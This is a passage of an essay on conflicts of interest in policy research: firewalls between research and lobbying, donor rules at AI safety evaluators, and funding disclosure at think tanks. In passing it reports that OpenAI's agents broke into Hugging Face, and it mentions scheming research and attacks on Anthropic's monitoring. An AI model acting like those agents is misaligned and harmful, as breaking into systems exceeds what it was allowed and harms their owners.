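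Brookings' *Summary of Conflict of Interest Rules for Non-Resident Scholars* (2016) covers people who are affiliated with the institution but work mainly elsewhere. They must use their primary affiliation when testifying before Congress and may not use Brookings' name on writing connected with consulting. Their online biographies must list any consulting and stay up to date. Brookings also asks outside contributors about financial support and other interests, and its *Acknowledgement and Disclosure Form* (2025) lets Brookings publish relevant answers alongside their work.

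Lipton and colleagues interviewed Litan and his co-author Hal Singer, who disagreed about how much such disclosure achieves. Their policy brief had estimated that treating internet providers like telephone companies would lead to $15 billion in new fees, a figure they later cut to $11 billion. The brief named their consulting firm but not its clients, which included AT&T and Verizon. A cable industry association, also a client, then built an advertising campaign on the brief. Singer thought disclosure was the "antidote", but Litan admitted that disclaimers often get dropped in public debate. Litan's point supports limiting the outside work itself, at least where it overlaps with a scholar's research.

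The Times investigation found dual roles at many institutions, but it did not measure how they affected findings. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar scholars who had no outside clients. Some of the people named disputed that money had changed their views. Carol Browner, a former environmental official who was a fellow at the Center for American Progress while the nuclear industry paid her, said she began supporting nuclear power before the industry hired her.

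A charity's lobbying affiliate may be the most relevant outside employer for its researchers. A Larkfield researcher who spends Fridays advising Larkfield Action on the labelling bill has a related second job, even if she receives both salaries in one payment. A rule like the Peterson Institute's, extended to affiliates, would make her choose between the two jobs.

### A measured test from Wall Street

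Investment banks provide better evidence on firewalls because outsiders can count their analysts' recommendations to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. The banks also earn fees by helping companies issue shares, and a company is unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst tells investors to sell its shares.

According to GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by Congress's audit agency, investigators alleged that bankers had evaluated analysts, influenced their pay and implicitly promised prospective clients favourable research. Ten firms settled with federal and state authorities in 2003 for more than $1.4 billion in penalties and other payments. Two more settled on similar terms in 2004.

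The rules are set out in the SEC's *Addendum A*, part of the settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of securities markets. Most of them have a plausible equivalent in a research charity:

| Rule for the banks | Equivalent at Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Research does not report to or through banking | The research director does not answer to a lobbyist |
| Bankers have no input into the research budget | Larkfield Action has no say in research spending |
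| Bankers have no input into analysts' pay or reviews, and quality and accuracy determine a significant part of a lead analyst's pay | Reviews reward sound work, whatever happens to the bill |
| Bankers do not choose which companies analysts cover, and a firm that stops covering a company publishes a final report giving its reasons | Lobbyists do not choose studies, and Larkfield explains publicly why it dropped one |
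| Analysts do not help win banking business | Researchers do not join lobbying meetings |
| Bankers and analysts discuss deals only through research managers or with legal or compliance staff present | Lobbyists send questions through the research director |

The settlement still let bankers ask what an analyst thought of a proposed deal, provided they went through a research manager or had a chaperone. Under a similar rule, Larkfield Action could tell the research director about the coming vote on labels, and she could decide whether it justified a study.

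The heads of research and banking could also share a boss, but only one with no direct responsibility for banking. By that standard, Larkfield's chief executive could supervise both research and lobbying if she did not direct the lobbying herself.

The settlement was stricter about affiliates than US tax law is. Separate incorporation was not enough to exempt an investment adviser affiliated with a bank from the rules. To be exempt, the adviser could not share with the bank any officers or employees able to influence the adviser's research. The bank also needed written policies against such influence and an independent assessment of those policies every year.

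### What happened to the recommendations

Before the reforms, analysts whose bank had recently helped a company issue shares were more likely than others to recommend buying them. In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found that these analysts were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations after the reforms. Optimistic recommendations also became less frequent overall and more informative, but analysts with ties to the company remained reluctant to issue pessimistic ones.

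Investors learned less from recommendations as a whole. Neutral and pessimistic ratings became more common, but each was less informative. Part of the decline may have come from many brokerages replacing their five-point rating scales with three-point ones, which cannot separate a strong "buy" from an ordinary one. This evidence suggests that the reforms removed one form of bias without making the research more useful overall.

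It is hard to know how much of the change came from the firewall. According to the GAO, the study's "after" period began in September 2002, months before the settlement. New industry-wide rules had introduced disclosure and some separation earlier that year, and market conditions were changing too. Another study in the GAO's review found that "buy" ratings had outnumbered "sell" ratings by as much as 35 to 1, but that the ratio had fallen to 3 to 1 by June 2003. The share of "buy" ratings had begun to fall in mid-2000, before any of these reforms.

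*Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (Wu, Wilson and Wu, 2017) helps with this problem by comparing the United States with countries where the settlement had no direct effect. In both settings, it compares analysts whose employers were advising a company on a merger with unaffiliated analysts, before and after the settlement. Over the 180 days around a merger announcement, the extra optimism of affiliated analysts fell significantly more in the United States. The results for the 90 days before the announcement were mixed.

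Other research also suggests that bias fell. Five of the six studies of optimism that the GAO reviewed found fewer positive recommendations, more negative ones or both. Studies disagreed about whether recommendations had become more informative or profitable, and whether earnings forecasts had become more accurate.

Separation also had drawbacks. According to *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures* (2015), many of the most highly ranked analysts left after the settlement stopped banks from tying analysts' pay to banking revenue, and their banks lost market share in stock offerings. A charity might likewise lose researchers who joined to change the law and do not want to leave that work to others.

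*Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* describes how analysts began to signal enthusiasm after the settlement by labeling their best ideas "top picks." Banking clients were more likely to receive the label, which suggests that the conflict persisted in a new form. Yet the label was informative, because top picks were better investments than ordinary "buy" recommendations.

The settlement's special rules have ended. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) announced that the regulator had agreed to end them, partly because a 2015 rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) covers the same conflicts, and a court has since approved the change. In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's president, Cook, explains that its rules still stop bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and that they apply to more than 250 firms that were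 not in the settlement. They do not require a chaperone for every conversation between bankers and analysts, and Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected to losing that requirement.

Cook responds that in 2014 analysts at several firms broke FINRA's rules against soliciting banking business while still bound by the settlement's stricter terms. He has an interest in defending his own organization's rules. The case still shows that a detailed firewall can fail, though not how many violations the chaperones prevented.

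### How far the comparison reaches

The banks' experience supports separating researchers' pay and supervision from lobbying, because in both settings colleagues elsewhere in the organization gain or lose from what the research concludes. But a charity would find it harder to show that separation had worked. Many analysts rate the same company, so investors can compare the ratings of analysts with and without a conflict of interest, and later check them against the share price. By contrast, perhaps only Larkfield has tested these labels.

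Analysts and researchers also have different motives. A bank can remove much of an analyst's reason to please bankers by changing how it pays her. A Larkfield researcher on a fixed salary may want the labelling bill to pass as much as any lobbyist does, and changing whom she reports to will not change that. This makes affiliated analysts' reluctance to be negative worrying, because a firewall might stop Larkfield's researchers from exaggerating the benefits of labels but leave them slow to report that labels failed. However, this is inferred from banking, not from studies of charities.

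Enforcement also differs greatly. A court order bound the banks, independent monitors checked their compliance, and regulators could punish them. A think tank usually writes its own rules and decides whether someone has broken them. Small groups also lack the staff for some of these safeguards. A charity with twelve employees cannot give its researchers their own lawyers, but it can keep its lobbyists out of the researchers' performance reviews.

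### Rules and roles at AI safety groups

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data and forecasts about AI, has a broader ban than Brookings. Its staff have varied opinions about how the world should handle AI, but the organization states on its *Funders* page that it does not lobby, advocate any particular stance on AI policy or make policy recommendations.

Epoch AI may still point out what a policy would do. It gives the example of a regulation that applies only to developers who use more than a certain amount of computing power. Epoch might estimate how many developers the rule would affect, and add that keeping the number small would require a higher threshold. Someone on either side could check this conditional claim, but for a reader who already wants a narrow rule, it works much like a recommendation. Choosing which consequences to calculate also requires judgment, so the ban limits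 advocacy but doesn't eliminate it.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has a similar policy. Its *Intellectual Independence Policy* rules out lobbying, work that would require registration under FARA, and adopting positions on particular matters. It applies to employees and also to advisers and advisory committee members, the kind of loosely attached people who caused trouble for several institutions in the Times investigation. But its sentence on lobbying covers the institute's own activities and does not clearly forbid an adviser to lobby for another employer.

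METR, the evaluator, does some policy work. In March 2025 it suggested priorities to the White House science office for its AI Action Plan. That was advocacy rather than lobbying, because the plan was not legislation. METR's website lists policy staff separately from technical staff, but this does not show whether policy staff can influence a study. For its assessments of AI companies, METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose any that remain.

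METR also controls who inside the organization sees sensitive information. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of access, from public to internally siloed, that apply to subjects including policy work, funding and relationships with AI companies. The levels are mainly meant to prevent leaks, but METR could use them to keep policy staff away from unfinished findings.

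METR's description of itself contains no rule on lobbying, though it links to a fuller conflict-of-interest policy. This does not mean that METR lobbies or that its staff have no internal rule, but readers would have to look further or ask to find out. Epoch AI addresses lobbying directly on its page.

Shared leaders are a more direct concern in paired groups. The Center for AI Safety's president leads both research and policy engagement. If the president also directs lobbying, the arrangement would fail the condition that Wall Street's settlement placed on a shared boss. The CAIS Action Fund's team page lists no board members, so it is unclear from that page whether the two boards overlap, and the groups' shared name is not evidence that they do.

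Tax filings can show whether the center and its Action Fund share people, and whether Americans for Responsible Innovation and its sister charity do. Each organization's Form 990 lists its directors, officers and key employees, with the weekly hours they work for it and for related organizations. It is best to compare filings for the same year, because people change jobs and returns often appear long after the period they cover. A shared person's role also matters. A treasurer who handles both sets of accounts is less of a concern than an executive who approves the charity's reports and directs the affiliate's lobbying.

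## Rules on which money a research group accepts

Larkfield could give its researchers their own board and manager and still depend on a donor who wants the labelling bill to pass. Suppose one foundation provides $2 million of Larkfield's $5 million budget and also supports Larkfield Action. The foundation has never asked for a particular finding. But its grant ends in December, and the research director knows how many salaries it covers when she decides what to do with an experiment that undermines the case for the bill.

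The foundation also influences the research by choosing among proposals. If Larkfield proposes six studies and the foundation funds only the two most likely to help the bill, the published work will lean toward the bill even if the researchers carry out both studies impeccably. Researchers soon learn which proposals succeed and stop writing the others. This self-censorship leaves little trace, because the foundation never has to order it.

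A research group can limit donors' influence before a study begins by setting rules on which money it accepts. In *After Think-Tank Turmoil, Experts Weigh In on How to Curtail Influence* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2017), Andrew Rich, who wrote a book on think tanks, doubted that donors give large sums purely for research.

### What sponsorship does to conclusions

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, so researchers can compare outcomes by funder. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Andreas Lundh and four co-authors, reviewed 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

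Industry-sponsored studies were more likely than other studies to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product, with a risk ratio of 1.34. If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 1.19 to 1.51. Sponsored studies were also more likely to report results showing that the product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). The evidence on results was rated moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions low.

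The review's evidence on harmful side effects is much weaker. Its estimate came from only four papers, and the interval, from 0.64 to 2.93, is compatible with no difference. TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for open reporting of medical research, nevertheless summarized the review as finding that company studies routinely show fewer harms.

Ordinary checks of method would not have exposed the bias. Sponsored studies did as well as others on random assignment, follow-up and the reporting of planned outcomes. They did better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often, with a risk ratio of 0.83 across six papers. Larkfield's softened sentence about labels shows the same mismatch between conclusion and results.

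Sponsorship is similarly associated with conclusions in nutrition research. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable conclusion were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study than when industry had paid nothing. Among intervention studies, none of the 16 funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the other 19.

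These numbers do not apply to policy research, where many sponsors have nothing to sell. The Cochrane review's comparison group includes every other funding source, so the review cannot show whether foundations bias the work they fund. Part of the gap might also arise because companies fund trials of products they already expect to succeed, although Lundh and his co-authors interpret it as industry bias.

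The exercise would be hard to repeat for think tanks, because two of them rarely study the same question and many do not reveal who paid for a given report. The medical evidence gives policy groups good reason to worry about a sponsor with a stake in the answer, but it does not show how large the effect would be in policy research.

### The rules at five AI safety groups

AI companies are the obvious sponsors with a stake in AI safety findings, and groups in the field differ greatly in how they treat money from these companies. Apollo Research, an evaluator like METR, specializes in "scheming", in which an AI model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. FAR.AI is a charity that does technical research and some consulting. GovAI studies the governance of AI, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank.

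| Group | Money from AI companies | Other terms | Date of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Takes no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but uses free tokens | Current in November 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | Fees never depend on results, and companies it evaluates may not give it separate grants or investments | November 2025 |
| FAR.AI | Consulting fees, up to 10% of annual revenue | Promises to disclose the share of revenue from for-profit developers | Undated, online in June 2026 |
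| GovAI | No donations from for-profit organizations "currently" | Refuses donations that it believes might compromise its independence or accuracy | Undated and probably old |
| IAPS | None from any for-profit organization | Has a separate policy on funding and independence | Launch announcement, online in May 2024 |

Frontier companies develop the most advanced models, and tokens are the units of usage they charge for. Apollo Research's terms come from its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), and FAR.AI's come from its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*.

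The last two rows may be out of date. The page with GovAI's rule still describes the group as a temporary project of another charity, Effective Ventures. IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* dates from the think tank's launch and describes its plans for 2024. Readers who want to rely on either promise can ask the group for its current policy.

Small differences in wording change which money a rule covers. GovAI's rule concerns donations, so a company could perhaps still pay it a fee for a service. IAPS refuses "funding", which is broader. Neither statement mentions gifts from a company's employees, who may own shares worth more than a corporate grant. METR's rule covers these gifts, including any that an employee directs someone else to make. FAR.AI counts money from charities acting on behalf of a developer toward its 10% cap, so a company cannot avoid the cap by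 paying through its own foundation.

METR's rule used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Nearly half of its budget could therefore have come from people whose wealth depended on the companies it evaluated. The present ban removes that risk, but its wording covers only employees, not outside investors or former employees who still own shares.

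METR also receives money from governments. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of its donors, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. These bodies don't sell AI models, but they have policies to defend, and METR's published rule does not restrict funding from them.

### Whether evaluators should charge the companies

METR refuses payment because its job includes checking the arguments that AI companies make about the safety of their own models. It therefore has to pay every salary from donations. The people best able to check such arguments could usually work for the companies instead, and METR wrote in its appeal that rising pay at AI companies made recruitment harder.

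Apollo Research generally asks the companies whose models it evaluates to pay market rates, at least until the field develops other ways to fund evaluations. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and it wants evaluation to grow into an industry like larger, established ones. FAR.AI adds that charging is fairer to donors, because when a charity tests a rich company's model for free, the charity's donors are subsidizing that company.

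Apollo's ban on fees that depend on results prevents the worst contracts, such as one that pays a bonus if the model passes, but an evaluator can still hope to be hired again. Suppose a company pays an evaluator $500,000 per model and releases three models a year. The evaluator receives the full $500,000 for a damning report, but it knows, without the company mentioning it, that it may lose $1.5 million of work the following year.

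A cap on total income from companies deals with this problem more directly. FAR.AI's cap is 10%, so if it had revenue of $10 million, for-profit developers together could provide at most $1 million. Losing all of that money would hurt, but the organization would survive. Apollo's published norms contain no such cap. A group that earns most of its income from evaluations, though, could not operate under a 10% limit unless donors or governments paid for the rest.

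METR refuses fees from AI companies but still depends on them for access to their models. Its *Featured Research* page lists 22 risk assessments and marks 19 of them as partnerships. The other three had no company involvement, and all tested Chinese models that anyone can download. A company that disliked METR's findings could stop supplying free tokens or refuse early access to its next model, and no donor could replace that early access. METR acknowledged in its appeal that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free access as an example.

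This dependence grows as evaluators start to work inside the companies. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal systems. This lets METR see far more than an outside test would, but it also means that Anthropic provides much of what METR needs to do the work, even though neither pays the other.

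METR's refusal of company money still seems the better protection while donors can afford it. Evaluators who took a company's fees would depend on it for their salaries as well as their access, and readers can understand "no payment" without studying a contract. Refusing company money has not left METR short of funds. It announced on its *Updates* page in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But few evaluators could raise that much, and a field with only one or two well-funded evaluators would give companies little outside scrutiny. If AI companies paid a levy and a public body chose the evaluator for each model, the companies would fund evaluations without deciding which evaluators to hire again.

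Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It expected demand for its evaluations to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It also raised money from investors to build products, beginning with software that monitors AI coding agents. It said philanthropy would still fund some of its research and governance work.

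The change creates a conflict of interest that the norms of November 2025 do not mention. Apollo planned to offer its products first to companies that develop or use the most advanced AI agents, which could include companies whose models it evaluates. A developer might then be worth more to Apollo as a software customer than as an evaluation client. The norms forbid grants and investments from such companies but don't clearly cover product sales or investors who own shares in AI companies.

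As a safeguard, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The mission director can object to a bad contract, but the other two directors can overrule the objection unless the company's rules give that seat a veto.

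### When one foundation funds research and advocacy

Research groups that refuse company money usually rely more on philanthropy, and in AI safety much of that money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. GovAI says on an undated page that most of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI, which does not lobby or recommend policies, lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving for general support in October 2026.

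Open Philanthropy has also funded groups much closer to lawmaking, including the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliate campaigned for SB 1047. In 2023 it gave more than $15 million to RAND, a large research organization that advises the US government. Politico reported that year that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The foundation has thus supported both people who produce evidence and people who press for rules. This is not proof that it paid for lobbying, because a grant to a charity need not pay for its affiliate's lobbying, and an executive order is not legislation.

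Every rule in the table would allow Larkfield to take money from the foundation that also funds Larkfield Action, because the foundation isn't a company and its founders don't work for one. Even if a firewall kept Larkfield's lobbyists from ever speaking to a researcher, the foundation's staff would still read reports from both organizations and decide on both grants. The researchers will notice if the staff measure success by whether the bill passes.

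Larkfield could cover this case with a rule that treats any donor who funds lobbying for the labelling bill as an interested party in research on labels. It could then refuse the donor's money for that research, or accept only general support up to a fixed share of Larkfield's budget. In a small field, Larkfield may find no neutral donor to replace the lost money, because a foundation that cares enough about AI to pay for research is likely to have views on how governments should regulate AI.

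Coefficient Giving has faced a more specific accusation over its ties to Anthropic. Its founding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Forbes reported that the couple moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that could be worth up to $7.7 billion. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

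Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, claimed in September 2026 that money from these shares supports METR, which then reviews Anthropic favourably. He claimed the money also pays for alarming journalism about AI through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Protos did not check his claims. More prominent critics made similar complaints. Crozier (2026) made the charge in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. According to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, questioned METR's links with people and investors close to Anthropic.

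Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. Protos also quotes METR's policy, which says the group has never taken payment for assessments that identify a company and "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving had supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors do not control its reporting.

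Moskovitz's reply answers the charge of personal enrichment, but a foundation can also have a financial interest. If the shares rise, it has more to give away, and its grantees can hope for more money. Coefficient Giving's legal separation does not change this as long as money from Good Ventures pays for its grants. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary of its internal rules, covers the relationships and investments of its staff but does not mention the holdings of the people or foundations whose money it distributes.

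The case against METR is weaker. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures appears on METR's list of supporters, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, which can hide the original donor, so an indirect link remains possible. METR has also published findings that Anthropic had no commercial reason to welcome. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. One such report cannot show that METR is unbiased, but it is evidence against the claim that Anthropic's friends are buying good reviews.

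Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that the problem extends beyond any one grant. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Berger expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. He presents this figure as a model projection, and Stan did not verify it. If Berger is right, the budget for scrutinizing AI companies will rise and fall with their share prices.

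That prospect does not mean investors will dictate findings. Redwood was investigating OpenAI, while the best-documented holding behind Coefficient Giving's money is in Anthropic, a competitor, so one might as easily suspect the funder of wanting OpenAI to look bad. The more general concern is that evaluators could lose funding when they are most needed, for instance if a serious accident caused AI shares to collapse.

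### Unrestricted grants, several donors and endowments

A dispute at New America, a liberal think tank in Washington, shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a donor interfered. In 2017, New America parted with Open Markets, an anti-monopoly program that had criticized Google. Google and the executive chairman of its parent company had both given New America substantial funding. Barry Lynn, who led the program, said New America had expelled it for criticizing Google.

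New America called the dispute a personnel issue. Its managing editor, Fuzz Hogan, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that no funder had ever suggested firing Lynn or withdrawing money over his program's work. Even if that is true, New America's leaders might have worried about Google's reaction, and outsiders have no good way to find out whether they did.

Lynn recalled that New America mostly declined corporate donations in his early years there because it feared businesses would try to sway the research. His new organization refuses them altogether. Phil Buchanan, who advises foundations at the Center for Effective Philanthropy, said the top leaders of groups that take corporate money should tell donors at the start that they will not control the work, and should be ready to turn down money with strings attached. That would have prevented a misunderstanding with Google, but losing the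 company's money would have been just as hard for New America.

A group may spend an unrestricted grant on anything within its mission, so the donor can't choose individual studies. Larkfield could run the labelling experiment without writing a proposal for it. However, unrestricted money can also make offending a donor risky for the whole group. If Google had paid only for one project at New America, a quarrel with Google would have threatened only that project. When a donor covers general costs, one critical program can endanger salaries throughout the group, which gives colleagues who have nothing to do with that program a reason to object to it.

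A longer grant reduces this pressure. If Larkfield receives $10 million over five years, its researchers can publish the experiment in the second year knowing that the money will last for three more. The pressure returns as the grant nears its end, so it helps if Larkfield's large grants expire at different times.

A research group with several donors is less dependent on any one of them. Losing a foundation that provides 40% of Larkfield's budget could force it to close whole teams, while losing one that provides 5% would mostly be an inconvenience. METR's *Why donate?* presents its wide range of independent donors as part of what keeps its evaluations trustworthy. METR also recommends giving through every.org, which combines donations and passes them on without restrictions, so those donors cannot pay for a favourite project.

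The number of donors matters less if they all want the same thing. Ten foundations that support the labelling bill would react to the experiment much as one would, and ten donors who made their money from the same AI company would all lose money at the same time. A second donor who opposed the bill would make Larkfield more independent than nine more who supported it.

An endowment, a fund whose investment income pays for a group's work, largely removes the need to renew funding. If Larkfield spent 4% of its endowment each year, it would need $125 million to cover its $5 million budget. The founding donor could still have influence through a seat on the board, so the terms of the gift should bar the donor from the board. Larkfield would also have to watch what the fund owned. If the gift arrived as shares in an AI company and Larkfield kept them, its income would depend on the industry it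 studied.

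## Publishing who paid

A rule about which money Larkfield accepts means little to readers unless they can see who gave it. Most think tanks that name their donors leave out the exact amount each one gave or what the money paid for, which are often the details readers need most.

### What readers learn from each kind of disclosure

Suppose Tagline, a company that sells labelling software, gives Larkfield $300,000. Of this, $100,000 is for general costs and $200,000 pays for the survey on whether voters like labels. If the labelling bill passes, political campaigns across the country will need software like Tagline's.

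| Level of disclosure | What Larkfield publishes | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| No names | Thanks to "our generous supporters" | Nothing about Tagline |
| Names only | Tagline, in an alphabetical list of 60 donors | A company that would profit from the bill supports Larkfield, with $500 or perhaps $2 million |
| Names with amounts | Tagline: $300,000 | Tagline provides 6% of Larkfield's $5 million budget |
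| Amounts tied to studies | Tagline: $100,000 for general costs, $200,000 for the label survey | Tagline paid for the survey but not for the experiment |

A company that provides 6% of the budget looks like a minor donor, so readers would not guess that it paid for the survey. Larkfield should also name Tagline in the survey, because a senator's aide who receives it by email is unlikely to look up the donor list.

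Many think tanks publish ranges instead of exact amounts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), for example, has used a category for gifts of $100,000 to $499,999, which would include Tagline's. Wider ranges give readers less information. According to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, the Council on Foreign Relations' top category for corporate members starts at $100,000 and has no upper limit, so a $10 million gift would look the same as one of $100,000.

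A small gift can matter if it pays for a study in which the donor has a stake. Lipton and Williams found that General Atomics, which makes Predator drones, gave CSIS only tens of thousands of dollars while the center was studying drone policy. The study supported making drone exports easier, which the company wanted. In a list of donors sorted by size of gift, General Atomics would have appeared far below the large defence contractors.

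In October 2015 the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, released a report in a congressional office building arguing for more aircraft carriers. The report did not disclose that Huntington Ingalls, the only company that builds carriers, had paid for the study with a $100,000 contribution. The company had also received regular briefings and been able to suggest changes to early drafts. Hudson called the omission a mistake and added the disclosure months later. The report's author, Bryan McGrath, said he had always supported carriers and had not accepted all of the company's suggestions. Huntington Ingalls had earlier turned down his offer to write a study as a private consultant, and he told the reporters that "a think tank has more prestige."

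Sponsors can also pay through another organization. A month later, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments published a similar report without disclosing that the Navy League, a nonprofit, had funded it. Naming the Navy League would have helped, but readers would still have had to find out that Huntington Ingalls was a large donor to the league.

FAR.AI, the AI safety charity that caps its income from AI companies, promises in *We are committed to transparency* to disclose funding in its papers and to make clear when paid consulting has informed its research. It also posts its tax returns. However, it signs nondisclosure agreements with some clients, and these often prevent it from commenting publicly on its tests of unreleased models.

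### What US law makes public

US law does not require think tanks to publish their donors' names. The public version of a charity's Form 990 breaks revenue down only into broad types, such as contributions and investment income. Charities list their largest donors on a separate schedule for the IRS and may remove the names from the public copy. Since 2020, 501(c)(4) organizations have not had to give the IRS their largest donors' names.

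Readers can sometimes identify donors from the donors' own tax returns. Private foundations must list their grants in their public returns, and other charities report larger grants to US organizations. A foundation's gift to Larkfield would therefore appear in the foundation's return even if Larkfield didn't disclose it, but readers couldn't find a direct gift from Tagline or a wealthy individual this way. Gifts through donor-advised funds, which are accounts that donors hold at a charity, appear under the name of the charity that manages the account. Epoch AI goes beyond the tax rules by naming the people behind several such gifts, including $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

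Federal lobbying reports don't name an organization's ordinary donors. They could show that Larkfield Action spent $90,000 lobbying for the labelling bill without revealing that the money came from Tagline.

Experts who testify before the House of Representatives must file "Truth in Testimony" forms. According to the Quincy Institute, rules adopted in January 2021 required witnesses to report foreign grants from the previous two years and any fiduciary role, such as a board seat, in an organization with an interest in the hearing. The forms had to be public 24 hours before the testimony. A gift from an American company such as Tagline falls outside these categories. Some witnesses volunteer more, but many ignore the forms. A Hudson fellow who testified about drones, for example, voluntarily named three defence contractors. The Quincy Institute also found that 34% of think tank witnesses before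 the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024 came from organizations that disclosed almost nothing about their donors.

The law requires the most disclosure when the money is foreign. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), an organization that does political work at a foreign government's request may have to register and report exactly how much it received and what it did in return. Purely academic work is exempt, and think tanks have relied on that exemption. In 2020 the Justice Department began asking some of them to register, and the Center for International Policy did. But in February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which makes prosecuting a think tank much less likely.

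In January 2025 the Quincy Institute asked Congress to require nonprofits that seek to influence policy to name every corporate or government donor that gave more than $10,000. In 2026, about 40% of the 75 foreign policy think tanks the institute tracked still named no donors, according to its *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*.

### How outsiders rate think tanks

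Where think tanks have no legal duty to disclose their donors, outside groups have tried to embarrass secretive ones by scoring them. Transparify, an international project, awarded zero to five stars. Two raters independently searched each think tank's website, and a third person settled disagreements. Think tanks could challenge their scores, according to CMI's *Promoting transparency among nonprofit organizations*. Transparify's *What is think tank transparency?* describes a two-star think tank as one that lists many or all of its donors with little or no financial information. To get five stars, a think tank had to show who gave, how much and for which projects, according to Transparify's *How We Rate Think Tanks’ Financial Transparency*. The project last updated its ratings in 2018.

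The Quincy Institute's Think Tank Funding Tracker, launched in 2025, uses a simpler score. A think tank earns one star for publishing a donor list, one for having no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more, and one for updating the list every year. It earns two more stars if it gives exact amounts, or one more if it groups donations into four or more funding ranges.

Larkfield could therefore earn all five stars by publishing "Tagline: $300,000" without mentioning that Tagline paid for the survey. Transparify's top score would have required that detail. Transparify's standard is better for someone deciding whether to trust a particular study, even though its ratings are out of date.

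The Quincy Institute scored 50 prominent US think tanks in its first edition and found that nine were fully transparent, 23 were partly transparent and 18 revealed almost nothing. The Stimson Center, the Middle East Institute and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs published exact amounts. The share that name no donors appears to have risen from 36% to about 40% since then, but the newer edition covers a larger group, so this does not prove that think tanks have become more secretive. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports a separate international survey in which 35% of respondents in the United States and Canada disclosed their funding sources, compared with 58% in Africa and 67% in Asia.

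The Quincy Institute has its own stake in these ratings. It campaigns against a militarized foreign policy, and its tracker counts money only from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. It also gave itself four stars. Its scoring questions are factual, and anyone can check the answers, but its interpretation of the results needs more caution. The 2026 figures included more than $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024. When Quincy announced them, it suggested that such funding might explain why many think tanks supported the war with Iran. Donors may equally have chosen think tanks that already held those views.

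Three of the think tanks it criticized for promoting the war, including the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), published no donor lists, so the tracker could not link their position to their funding. AEI has a policy against taking money from foreign governments, but outsiders cannot verify that it follows this policy. Two of its donors became public when the moderator of an AEI event thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support.

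### Brookings and its corporate donors

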